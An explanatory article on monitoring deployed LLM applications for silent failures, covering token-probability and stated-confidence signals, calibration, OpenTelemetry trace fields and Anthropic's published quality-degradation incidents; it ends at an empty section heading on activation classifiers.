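# Monitoring LLM applications for behaviour rather than errors: confidence, consistency and deviation from a baseline

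## Why a successful response can still be a wrong answer

A large language model (LLM) produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Companies use LLMs in applications such as support assistants, search tools and software that summarises documents or carries out tasks. Most of the tools for monitoring these applications come from ordinary web services, where the usual problems are servers that crash, slow down or return errors. LLM applications have these problems too, but they can also return a false answer quickly, in good English, with every technical check passed. A silent failure is a response that is wrong, or worse than usual, even though the request completed without a technical error.

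### What ordinary monitoring measures

Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of the company's book on running large services, recommends four "golden signals": latency (how long a request takes), traffic (how many requests arrive), errors (how many fail) and saturation (how close the machines are to capacity). Software usually counts errors by status code, the three-digit number a web server attaches to each reply. IANA's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Status Code Registry*, the official list, defines a code in the 200s as meaning that the action was "successfully received, understood, and accepted". "Understood" here refers to the form of the request, so a server can return a code in the 200s with a reply that is nonsense.

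Conventional services have this problem too. Google's engineers class a 200 response with the wrong content as an implicit error, and they note that only an end-to-end test, which exercises the whole system and inspects the result, can detect it. Such a test is feasible for a web page because somebody knows what the page should contain. But for a free-text answer to a new question, there is usually no stored correct answer to compare with. Latency doesn't help detect false answers either, since they take about as long to generate as true ones.

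Suppose a shop's support assistant uses the shop's help pages to answer 20,000 questions a day about orders, returns and deliveries. If it gets 4% of them wrong, it sends 800 wrong answers a day, all with a success code. That number could double overnight to 1,600, and none of the four signals would necessarily change. Reading every answer is impractical, since at a minute each it would take 333 hours a day. A person who reads 50 answers picked at random will find two wrong ones on average at the 4% error rate. The practical aim of behavioural monitoring is to choose 50 answers that are more likely to include wrong ones, and to detect when the number of wrong answers doubles.

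### Five kinds of silent failure

A fabricated fact is a statement with no basis in reality or in the documents the model had. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare retroactively, under a policy that did not exist, and a tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) attributes the failure to the lack of a component that checked the chatbot's claims against the airline's policies before a customer saw the response.

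A model can repeat a source accurately and still be wrong because the source is out of date. Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, the text the model receives. If the invented shop raises its delivery charge but forgets to update one help page, its assistant will keep quoting the old charge.

A refusal is wrong when the application should have answered the question. According to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*, when the model's safety classifiers decline a request, the response has status code 200 and a separate field contains the word "refusal". Anyone who checks only status codes will count that refusal as a success.

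Instructions can also be lost when part of the prompt or conversation never reaches the model. *Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes this happening during a stress test of a gateway, software that passes requests to several model providers. Two processes serving the same conversation each read the history, added a turn and wrote the history back, and the second write erased the first. Turns vanished and the answers got worse, but every request returned status 200. Pandey and Singh found the fault only because a separate measure of how well the model kept to its assigned persona fell without explanation.

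Last, the model may have changed. The application still calls it by the same name, but the provider has updated it, compressed it to run more cheaply, or sent the request to a smaller variant. Pandey and Singh include a category for such changes in their classification but leave it empty because they had no case that met their standard of evidence. People often discuss this failure, but an outsider can rarely prove it.

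It is hard to say how common silent failures are. Bajaj classifies 53% of 36 verifiable public incidents as silent, but that count leaves out incidents that never came to light, and Bajaj defines AI failure broadly enough to include the UK Post Office's Horizon accounting software. There is better evidence on how long silent failures last. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes a personal-assistant system with about 40 scheduled jobs, 4,286 unit tests and 827 further automated checks. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something failed while all automated indicators stayed green. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, and roughly 70% were discovered because a person read the output and noticed something odd. In one incident, a logging bug saved an error page where news items belonged, and the model wrote it up as a "platform crisis"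 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The follow-up paper, *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), reports that the tests and checks caught about 0% of failures in which a model turned an error into plausible prose. This evidence comes from one system, whose operator chose and classified the incidents. It also excludes failures that were still silent when Wu stopped counting, so the true maximum may well be longer than 60 days.

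### Monitoring and observability

A customer who receives the wrong delivery charge cannot tell which of these failures caused it, and often the operator cannot either, at least from a chart. DORA's *monitoring and observability*, from a research programme on how teams deliver software, distinguishes monitoring, which means gathering measurements chosen beforehand, from observability, which means being able to explore patterns "not defined in advance".

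In the invented shop, counting refusals each day is monitoring. If the count jumps on a Tuesday, observability lets an engineer find out on Wednesday whether the refused questions were mostly in German, and which version of the prompt they went through, even if nobody had planned a chart of either. That depends on having kept the right records, above all the trace. A trace is the stored record of one request through the application, including its prompts, retrieved documents, tool calls (requests the model makes to other software) and response.

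### Why the same question can receive different answers

Conventional software mostly gives the same output for the same input, so a different output is a reason for suspicion, but with language models such differences are often normal.

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For Claude models, a token averages about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software then samples one, meaning it draws a token at random according to those probabilities, as the University of New Mexico's series on LLM literacy explains. The software adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

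Temperature is a setting that reshapes the probabilities before the draw. The model first computes a raw score z for each token. The software divides every score by the temperature T, as Real Python describes, and a function called softmax turns the results into probabilities that add up to one:

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose the invented assistant has written "You can return this within" and only three tokens can come next: "30" with a probability of 60%, "14" with 30% and "60" with 10%, at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes the probabilities to 78%, 20% and 2%, while raising it to 2 changes them to 47%, 33% and 19%. If the right answer is 30 days, then at a temperature of 1 four customers in ten will read a wrong number, and they can't tell from the sentence that another number was more probable.

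At a temperature of zero, the software by convention always takes the most probable token, which makes the output nearly repeatable. Some variation remains because providers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch slightly alters the arithmetic. Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines Lab as saying that the main cause is the changing load on the server, which changes the batch size. The lab got 80 different completions from 1,000 runs at temperature zero (recounted in *GYROval*, 2026). When it used software whose arithmetic does not depend on the batch, all 1,000 completions were identical. *M-GATE* (2026) points out that the variation at temperature zero occurs at the few places where two options are almost equally probable, though a switch between them can change the rest of the response.

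The size of the effect depends on the model. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), identical prompts at temperature zero gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs with gpt-4o-mini and 9% with llama3.1-8b, both small models. At temperature 0.7, almost every run produced a new text. Much of this variation is in wording. For example, "within 30 days" and "you have 30 days" are different strings but give the same answer.

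Operators can't always turn the temperature down, either. DeepSeek's documentation says its reasoning model accepts the setting but ignores it. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports a small check of this in which two identical requests at temperature zero produced the same correct result by derivations that differed token by token. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* for October 2026, a request to Claude Haiku 5.5 that sets the temperature can fail with an error.

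### Three questions a monitor can answer

This variation rules out simple string comparison for monitoring, but it also provides information. If an assistant replies "30", "14" and "30" to the same question, the replies show an inconsistency that a single reply would have hidden.

Confidence signals help judge whether a single response is doubtful. A confidence signal is any number meant to estimate how likely a response is to be right, computed without knowing the right answer. Examples include the 60% probability on the token "30" and the degree of agreement among the model's answers when the software asks it the same question several times.

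Checking whether the system contradicts itself requires comparing its answers to at least two related questions. Suppose one customer of the invented shop asks how long she has to return shoes and is told 30 days, while another asks about the return window for footwear and is told 14. At least one of these answers is wrong, and a consistency check can establish that without any record of the shop's policy.

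Monitoring can detect a change in behaviour since last month by measuring how far an application's responses as a whole deviate from a baseline, which is a record of its past behaviour. If refusals rose from 2% of responses in October to 5% in November, the questions, the model or the documents have probably changed, even if each refusal looks reasonable by itself. A lasting change like this is called drift.

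These signals can't replace one another. An application can use a confidence score to hold back a single answer before the customer reads it, but a monthly comparison with a baseline comes too late for that. The comparison also doesn't show whether past answers were correct, so an assistant that consistently gets 4% of its answers wrong will show no deviation. Some errors, such as those caused by a help page that has been wrong since launch, may trigger none of the signals.

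### Calibration and AUROC

Two measures of quality come up wherever people test confidence signals, and they are easy to confuse.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and observed accuracy. A signal that assigns 80% confidence to 1,000 answers is well calibrated at that level if 800 of them are right. If only 650 are right, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a signal ranks wrong answers above right ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one wrong and one right answer (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5),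 so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

A signal can be well calibrated but have a poor AUROC, or the reverse. If the invented assistant gave every answer 96% confidence, it would be perfectly calibrated, because 96% of its answers are right. But those scores would not help find the 800 wrong answers, and their AUROC would be 0.5. Halving every score of a good signal makes it poorly calibrated without changing its AUROC.

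### The state of practice

Few organisations can reliably assess output quality in production beyond error rates and latency, according to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026). *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026), report AI 800-4 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the obstacles in more detail. It draws on 87 papers and three virtual workshops held in April and May 2025, which had more than 200 attendees in total. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme. The report shows what practitioners worry about, but it doesn't measure how many organisations have each problem.

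Rao and colleagues arrive at six categories of monitoring:

- functionality: whether the system continues to work as intended
- operational: whether it maintains consistent service across its infrastructure
- human factors: whether it is transparent to people and of high quality
- security: whether it withstands attacks and misuse
- compliance: whether it adheres to laws and other rules
- large-scale impacts: whether it promotes human flourishing

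Status codes and latency belong to operational monitoring, but most of the silent failures above concern functionality. Rao and colleagues observe that practitioners seemed more concerned with how to monitor functionality than with what to monitor.

Drift is one of the difficulties they record. One participant asked, "How to detect when a model becomes stale?" Others wanted to know whether anyone had established a performance baseline, and how large a deviation from it should trigger a review. Another difficulty is the lack of ground truth, meaning known right answers to check against. After deployment, these are often late, expensive or unavailable. In the invented shop, the only sign of a wrong answer might be a complaint three weeks later, and most of the 800 customers will never complain.

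Fragmented logs make both problems worse. The parts of an application often run on different machines and keep separate records. In the invented shop, the document search might log which help page it found, the model provider might log the request, and the order database might log a lookup, with no common identifier linking them. An engineer could have all three records and still not know what input the model had received when it gave a particular customer the wrong answer.

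## Two incidents that raised no errors, and the records that would expose them

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published accounts of two periods when its products got worse while requests kept completing normally, one in August and September 2025 and the other in March and April 2026. Each decline had three separate causes, and both times customers noticed the problem before the company's own tests detected it. The dates and causes in these accounts are enough to work out which recorded field would have distinguished the bad requests from the good ones.

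### August to September 2025: three faults in the servers

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's graphics processors and Google's TPUs, and sells access directly and through Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, on 5 August 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 started going to the wrong servers, which were meant for a forthcoming version that could read a million tokens at once. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, the distribution of requests among servers, unintentionally sent many more short requests to these long-context servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted.

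The routing was also "sticky": a follow-up message usually went to the same server as the message before it, so one user could have a bad conversation from start to finish while a colleague saw nothing wrong. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. On Bedrock, the share of misrouted requests never rose above 0.18%.

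On 25 August a misconfiguration reached the TPU servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The problem affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

A day after the misconfiguration, Anthropic deployed new code for choosing the next token. In December 2024 its engineers had found that the TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, because parts of the calculation ran at different numerical precisions and could rank different tokens first, and they had added a workaround. They removed it because the new code dealt with the precision problem, but the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. For certain batch sizes and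 model configurations, that method could return completely wrong results. In the invented shop's return-period example, dropping the top token, "30", leaves "14" with 75% and "60" with 25%, so every customer reads a wrong number. With the real bug, the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the result.

Users began complaining in early August. Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and began investigating only late in the month, when they had become more frequent. It deployed the routing fix on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began, and finished rolling it out to its own platforms by 16 September. In *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident, the company thanked users for detailed reports that helped isolate the bugs.

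Before a release, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers try the system by hand, and deploys first to a small "canary" group. The evaluations did not detect the degradation that users described, in part because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic does not separately explain why the canary deployment missed it, but probably any difference in the small group would have had to be measured with the same insensitive evaluations. A later change to the load balancer, which looked harmless, made the routing fault serious. When complaints spiked on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that change.

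### March to April 2026: three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints in the later incident to three changes in Claude Code, the software that assembles each request and sends it to the model. The models and the servers worked as intended.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long reasoning had made the interface look frozen. This setting controls how long the model works through a problem before answering. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default, and on 7 April the company changed it back to high.

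On 26 March, Anthropic changed Claude Code to make old sessions cheaper to resume. Providers cache a processed copy of a recent prompt so that the next message in the conversation costs less, and they delete the copy after a period of inactivity. A session that had been idle for an hour would have lost its copy anyway, so Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once when the session resumed. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning again on every later turn. The model kept editing files with less and less record of why it had started, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The repeated clearing also made requests miss the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some customers used up their allowances unusually fast. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

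On 16 April, Anthropic added a length limit to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's input. The model had to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and most final responses to 100 words. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss in performance. During the investigation, engineers ran a wider set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the limit on 20 April.

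Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March but did not publish its explanation until 23 April. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame.

The tests missed the lost reasoning because it occurred only in sessions left idle for an hour. An unrelated change to how Claude Code displays reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, and an internal experiment made it even harder to reproduce. The bug got past human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and daily use by staff, many of whom were not running the same build as the public. Even after receiving complaints, Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. The length limit passed because the original evaluations were too narrow. Internal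 tests did show slightly worse results with the lower effort setting, but the company judged the gain in speed to be worth it.

How much worse Claude Code became is uncertain. The 3% figure comes from one evaluation of one of the changes. Nolan also quotes the head of TrustedSec, a security company, whose team measured a 47% drop in code quality by its own count of defects, security issues and completed tasks. The two figures measure different things, and neither is the share of responses that were bad.

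Some of the most informative outside evidence came from a customer who had kept logs. Stella Laurenzo, who directs an AI group at the chip maker AMD, analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*. In her analysis, the average number of times Claude read code before making an edit fell from 6.6 to 2, according to Claw Times, which was relaying a report in The Register. The figure is second-hand, covers one team's work and can't be attributed to any one of the three changes. But the drop is large, and the team could measure it without knowing whether any particular edit was right.

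### Which field would have separated the requests

In all six cases, the affected requests had some property that the others lacked.

| Fault and start date | Symptom | Field that separates the requests | Who could see the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers, 5 August 2025 | Worse answers, often for a whole conversation | Type of server | Provider only |
| Corrupted output, 25 August 2025 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code | Hardware and server configuration | Provider only, though customers could see the symptom in the text |
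| Faulty token selection, 26 August 2025 | Same prompt works once and then fails | Hardware, version of the selection code, batch size | Provider only |
| Lower default effort, 4 March 2026 | Less intelligent work | Reasoning effort in the request | Customer and provider |
| Lost reasoning, 26 March 2026 | Forgetfulness, repetition, allowances that run out early | Longest idle time in the session, tokens read from the cache | Customer and provider |
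| Length limit, 16 April 2026 | Worse code | Version of the system prompt | Customer and provider |

The three faults in the 2026 incident were in software that ran on the customer's side, and a customer with good records could have found them all. Users could read the system prompt, for example. InfoQ mentions one who inspected it after 20 April and reported that the length instructions were still there. Another user complained that Anthropic should at least announce changes to the prompt. A customer can detect those changes without an announcement by storing a hash of the prompt, a short fingerprint computed from its text, and checking whether it changes.

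Customers had no such field for the 2025 faults. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the model's name changed, and customers could not see which server had answered. Customers can detect faults of this kind only from the model's behaviour. In this case, they could at most have noticed that bad answers clustered in certain conversations, or that the same questions got better answers through Bedrock.

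Token probabilities would have been of mixed help. The misconfiguration of 25 August raised the probability of nonsensical tokens, so a log might have shown a high probability for the stray Thai word. The faulty selection code could have been easier to detect, provided that the log recorded the probabilities before the faulty step. A log that lists "30" at 60% when "14" was chosen is unremarkable at a temperature of 1, but strong evidence of a fault at temperature zero.

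Anthropic presumably knew which server had handled each request, but it says it had no clear way to connect the complaints with its recent changes. Any operator therefore needs a dated list of deployments, prompt edits and configuration changes alongside the traces. Without that list, an investigator has no reason to check a field such as "server type" before hundreds of others.

### The minimum trace

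These incidents and the silent failures possible in the invented shop suggest ten things to record for every request. The last column of the table gives the corresponding field in OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data.

| Record | What it can expose | OpenTelemetry field |
|---|---|---|
| Model identifier as returned | A different version or a smaller model | `gen_ai.response.model` |
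| Prompt version | An edit to the instructions | Name only: `gen_ai.prompt.name` |
| Sampling and reasoning settings | A changed temperature or effort | `gen_ai.request.temperature` and others; none for effort |
| Retrieved document identifiers | An out-of-date help page | `gen_ai.retrieval.documents` |
| Tool calls | A skipped order lookup | `gen_ai.tool.name`, with separate fields for inputs and results |
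| Finish reason | Refusals, truncated answers | `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons` |
| Token counts | Cache misses, less reasoning | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` and others |
| Logprobs, where the provider offers them | Answers the model found improbable | None |
| Session age and idle time | Faults in long or resumed conversations | None, but `gen_ai.conversation.id` links the requests |
| User reaction | Answers that a customer rejected | None specific to users |

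The field names come from *Gen AI*, the list on OpenTelemetry's main site. OpenTelemetry now maintains the conventions in a separate repository, which may include newer fields.

The model identifier has to come from the response, because the request only records which model the application asked for. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) gives an example in which the application requests gpt-4o and a dated version, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, responds. InfoQ mentions complaints that Claude Code sends some tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, and that users can see this only in Claude Code's most detailed logs.

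A record of reasoning needs both the setting and the token count, because the text may be missing for reasons other than a drop in reasoning. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, writing on Hacker News as bcherny, told a user that Anthropic had hidden the reasoning from the display without changing how much the model reasoned. Anyone who took the missing text in the logs as a sign of less reasoning would have been mistaken.

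*Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) describes how OpenAI includes cached tokens in its count of input tokens, while Anthropic reports them separately. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens with 9,000 in the cache, OpenAI's count is 10,000 and Anthropic's is 1,000. OpenTelemetry's convention is to record the total, with the cached tokens as a breakdown. That breakdown is also useful for monitoring, because in a session with the lost-reasoning bug, the number of tokens read from the cache would have dropped turn after turn, with no pause to explain it.

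The user's reaction can be a thumbs-down, a repeated question or a request for a human. It is the only item on the list that comes from somebody who may know the right answer, so it can also provide labels for testing the other signals.

### What OpenTelemetry standardises

An OpenTelemetry trace consists of spans, each of which records one timed operation. When a customer of the invented shop asks where her parcel is, the trace might contain a span for the whole request and, inside it, one for the first call to the model, one for the lookup in the order database and one for the second call, which writes the answer. All of them carry the same trace identifier, so an engineer can compare what the database returned with what the model wrote.

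OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the names and meanings of the fields in these spans, but requires only two of them for every model call, the type of operation and the provider. It also requires the requested model and the conversation identifier when they are available. It recommends the returned model, the finish reason, the token counts and most sampling settings. Prompts, responses and the inputs and results of tool calls are recorded only if the operator turns this on. A trace can therefore comply with the conventions and still lack most of the information needed to expose the six faults.

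There is also a standard event for the score that an evaluator gives a response. Wang (2026) points out in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that this event only carries the score, and other software has to do the evaluating. An operator could store a thumbs-down in the same event under a name it chooses.

The conventions are not yet stable. OpenTelemetry set up a working group for them in April 2024 and moved them to their own repository in June 2026. Wang found no official release there on 21 August, and Holloran reports on 4 December that everything in the repository still has the status "Development", which means that names can change, and some already have. The main site lists the tokens written to a cache as `cache_creation`, while Holloran gives the name as `cache_write`. A chart that still uses the old name may go blank or fall to zero, which someone could mistake for a change in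 the application.

Older recording software adds to the confusion because OpenTelemetry tells it to keep producing the old fields until the operator opts in to the new ones. Covering a new framework also takes substantial engineering time, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026). The project is testing whether AI agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing the results. For now, operators do best to record the version of the conventions with each trace and add their own fields for prompt version, effort and logprobs.

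### Privacy and how long to keep a trace

The text of a conversation is the most useful and most sensitive part of a trace. Customers of the invented shop type in their names and addresses, and sometimes the reason they are returning a medical product. OpenTelemetry advises against capturing prompts and responses by default because they are sensitive and large. For production systems with sensitive data or heavy traffic, it recommends storing the text separately, with its own access rules, and putting only a reference to it in the trace. Greptime notes that anyone who can open the traces can read text kept directly in the spans.

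Anthropic's internal controls limit when engineers may read users' conversations, especially those that nobody has reported as feedback. The company says that in its 2025 incident these controls protected users but also kept engineers from the examples they needed to reproduce the bugs. Relying on reported conversations also leaves out customers who never notice an error.

Operators usually compromise in one of four ways, or combine them. One is sampling, which means keeping only some of the traces. If the invented shop keeps one in a hundred, it stores 200 a day, about eight of which contain wrong answers. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests would leave one or two affected traces a day in that sample. Software often decides whether to keep a trace when the request starts, before there is a response to judge. It is better to decide afterwards, and to keep every trace with a complaint or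 a suspicious score, plus a random sample of the rest for comparison.

Redaction, which removes personal details before storage, works best with consistent placeholders. If the software replaces one order number with "order A" wherever it occurs, and another with "order B", an engineer can still see that the customer asked about one order and the assistant answered about the other. If it blanks out both numbers, the engineer can't see that error in the record.

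Keeping traces for only a short time limits the harm from a leak, but it can also delete the records of normal behaviour needed for comparison. Suppose an engineer had started looking into the 2025 routing fault on 29 August. With 14 days of traces, her oldest record would have dated from 15 August, ten days after the fault began, and the degraded service would have looked normal. With 30 days of traces, she would have had six days of traffic from before the fault.

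The remaining option is to store only numbers derived from the text, such as its length, its language, whether it was a refusal, and any confidence score. Twenty such numbers for each of the invented shop's 20,000 daily requests take up about three megabytes a day, so the shop can keep them for years, although they are still personal data if they carry a customer's identifier. Laurenzo's count of reads before edits is one such number and requires only the names and order of the tool calls. But without the text, nobody can later compute a number they hadn't thought of beforehand. Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters after the corrupted output of August 2025, and an operator who had kept only response lengths and refusal counts that month could not have searched for the Thai words later. The shop could therefore keep the numbers for a year and the redacted text, in a restricted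 store, for 30 days.

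## Confidence signals from a single response

Of the ten items in the minimum trace, the logprobs are the most direct evidence of the model's confidence in its answer. An operator can compute several confidence signals from them without calling the model again. Other signals come from prompting the model to rate its confidence as a number, or from reading its internal state while it runs.

### Token probabilities and entropy

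A logprob is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to a token. It is zero for a probability of 1 and becomes more negative as the probability falls. Multiplying the probabilities of all T tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, but this product shrinks with every token. To compare answers of different lengths, people often take the T-th root, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) explain in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*:

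(p_1 × p_2 × … × p_T)^(1/T) = exp((1/T) Σ_t log p_t)

The result is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and its logarithm is the mean logprob. Perplexity, another common measure, is 1 divided by the geometric mean.

An average of token probabilities can hide a low probability on the token that matters most. Suppose the invented shop's assistant answers a question about returns with "within 30 days", and the three tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.99. Their product is 0.56, and its cube root, the geometric mean, is 0.83, which looks fairly safe. However, only "30" specifies the return period, and its probability is just 0.60. In a longer answer, the same token has even less effect on the average. If "30" appears among 39 other tokens at 0.99 each, the geometric mean is 0.98.

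The lowest token probability is 0.60 in both cases. *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) uses this measure for short final answers, because one wrong digit makes a whole number wrong. But in a reply of several sentences, the lowest probability may belong to a word like "Unfortunately", because the sentence could have begun in many ways. An operator can limit the score to tokens that carry facts, such as numbers, dates and product names, but somebody has to decide which tokens those are.

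Both measures use only the tokens that ended up in the answer. Entropy also takes the alternatives into account. At step t, it is

H_t = −Σ_v p_t(v) log p_t(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. In the earlier example, "30" had 60%, "14" had 30% and "60" had 10%, so the entropy is 0.90. It would be zero if one token had all the probability, and 1.10 if the three were equally probable. If the software happens to draw "14", the token probability is 0.30 but the entropy is still 0.90, because entropy describes the choice the model faced and doesn't depend on the outcome.

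Commercial providers that return logprobs usually return at most the 20 most probable tokens at each step, so the entropy sum usually stops there. This can matter in an extreme case. If "30" has a probability of 60% and 40 other tokens have 1% each, the full entropy is 2.15, while the top 20 tokens give only 1.18. But *Entropy Sentinel* (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, 2026) recomputed its measures for one small model with the full vocabulary, and the AUROC typically changed by about 0.002.

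In *LogitScope*, Ahmed, Ong and DeLuca (2026) add varentropy, the variance of −log p across the alternatives. They suggest that when entropy and varentropy are both high, the model is often choosing between distinct options, and that these places often coincide with fabricated content. Their demonstration uses a model with 135 million parameters and the preamble to the US Declaration of Independence, and finds that reversing the word order raises the average entropy from 1.70 to 6.33. This shows that entropy reacts to scrambled text, but the example contains no false answers, so it doesn't test their suggestion.

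These measures need almost no extra computation, since the model calculates the probabilities anyway. Storing the probabilities is more demanding. If the shop's answers average 100 tokens, keeping 20 logprobs per token means storing 40 million numbers a day. The shop can avoid this by storing only a few summary numbers for each answer.

### Uncertainty about wording, and the effect of length

Low token probabilities often reflect uncertainty about wording rather than about the answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give the example of a model that might name the capital of France with "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". The probability is divided among three phrasings of the same answer, so a monitor that looks only at the first token would report low confidence even when the model is sure of the answer. Comparing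 the meanings of several answers avoids this problem but requires more calls to the model.

The length of a response can also skew its confidence score. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) measured this effect in translation, mathematics and summarisation with Llama 3.1 8B. The probability of the whole sequence made longer outputs look more uncertain, while perplexity and mean entropy made them look less uncertain. Two operators could therefore log the same answers and disagree about which were doubtful because only one of them divided the log-probability by length.

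This also distorts published tests. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) points out that some automatic measures of correctness also give short answers higher scores. If the confidence signal and the correctness score are both lower for long answers, they will correlate even when neither is related to whether the answer is true.

Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, examined a popular score that averages token confidence over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and keeps the lowest average. A small reasoning model wrote 16 solutions to each of 500 mathematics problems. When used to compare solutions to the same problem, the score had an AUROC of 0.585 on competition problems and 0.625 on school problems. Preferring the shorter solution gave 0.715 and 0.636. After Mallappa removed the part of the score that length could explain,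 the AUROC was 0.49 and 0.52, which is no better than guessing. The score depends on length partly because a longer text gives a fluctuating signal more chances to reach a low value.

Mallappa tested only one model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and only on mathematics. Still, the check is easy enough for anyone to repeat. If the shop's confidence score is no better than a word count at identifying wrong answers, the shop can use the word count instead.

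### Confidence that the model states

An application can ask the model to include its confidence in its answer, as a number from 0 to 100. This works with any provider and uses only a few extra tokens. However, the number is generated text, and reasoning models tend to choose from a narrow range. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per question from three small models. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers clustered at the same high values as right ones.

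Larger models vary in how reliable their stated confidence is. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 commercial models, three times each. It scored them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and guessing among four options while stating 25% confidence scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, close to a human volunteer's 0.105. Five models did worse than guessing, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. More accurate models tend to get better Brier scores, so the ranking doesn't reflect calibration alone. A quarter of the questions were deliberately unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day, and few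 support questions are like that.

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested newer models on a task closer to the shop's. Six models each answered 41 questions about synthetic financial documents three times. When GPT-5.6-sol had only the relevant documents, it stated a confidence of at least 90 for all 123 answers. Its average confidence was 98.5, but only 82.9% of the answers were right. Fable 5's stated confidence was more useful. It gave 26 answers a confidence below 90, and a person who checked only those would have found eight of its 13 errors.

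The sample is small. The automatic grader also rejected some correct answers because of their format, so these figures probably understate the models' accuracy somewhat. In a harder version of the task, with irrelevant documents in the folder, the models stated a confidence of at least 80 for 72% of their wrong answers, but provisional regrading lowered this to about 50%. Both GPT-5.6-sol and Fable 5 already have successors, so an operator would need to repeat the test on the model in use.

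There is some evidence of improvement between generations. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had models judge whether a text was faithful to its source, and found that the verdicts of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more consistent with their stated confidence than those of earlier models. This consistency does not show that the verdicts were correct.

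Another method, P(True), has the model grade its own answer. The software sends the question and answer back, asks whether the answer is true, and reads the probabilities of "yes" and "no". If "yes" has a probability of 0.72 and "no" has 0.18, the confidence is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18) = 0.80. This method requires logprobs and a second call, which produces only one token but has to read the whole conversation again. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) used a similar yes-or-no question with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. With one of its three prompts, "yes" or "no" was sometimes missing from the returned tokens, so the wording needs testing first.

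### Classifiers that read hidden activations

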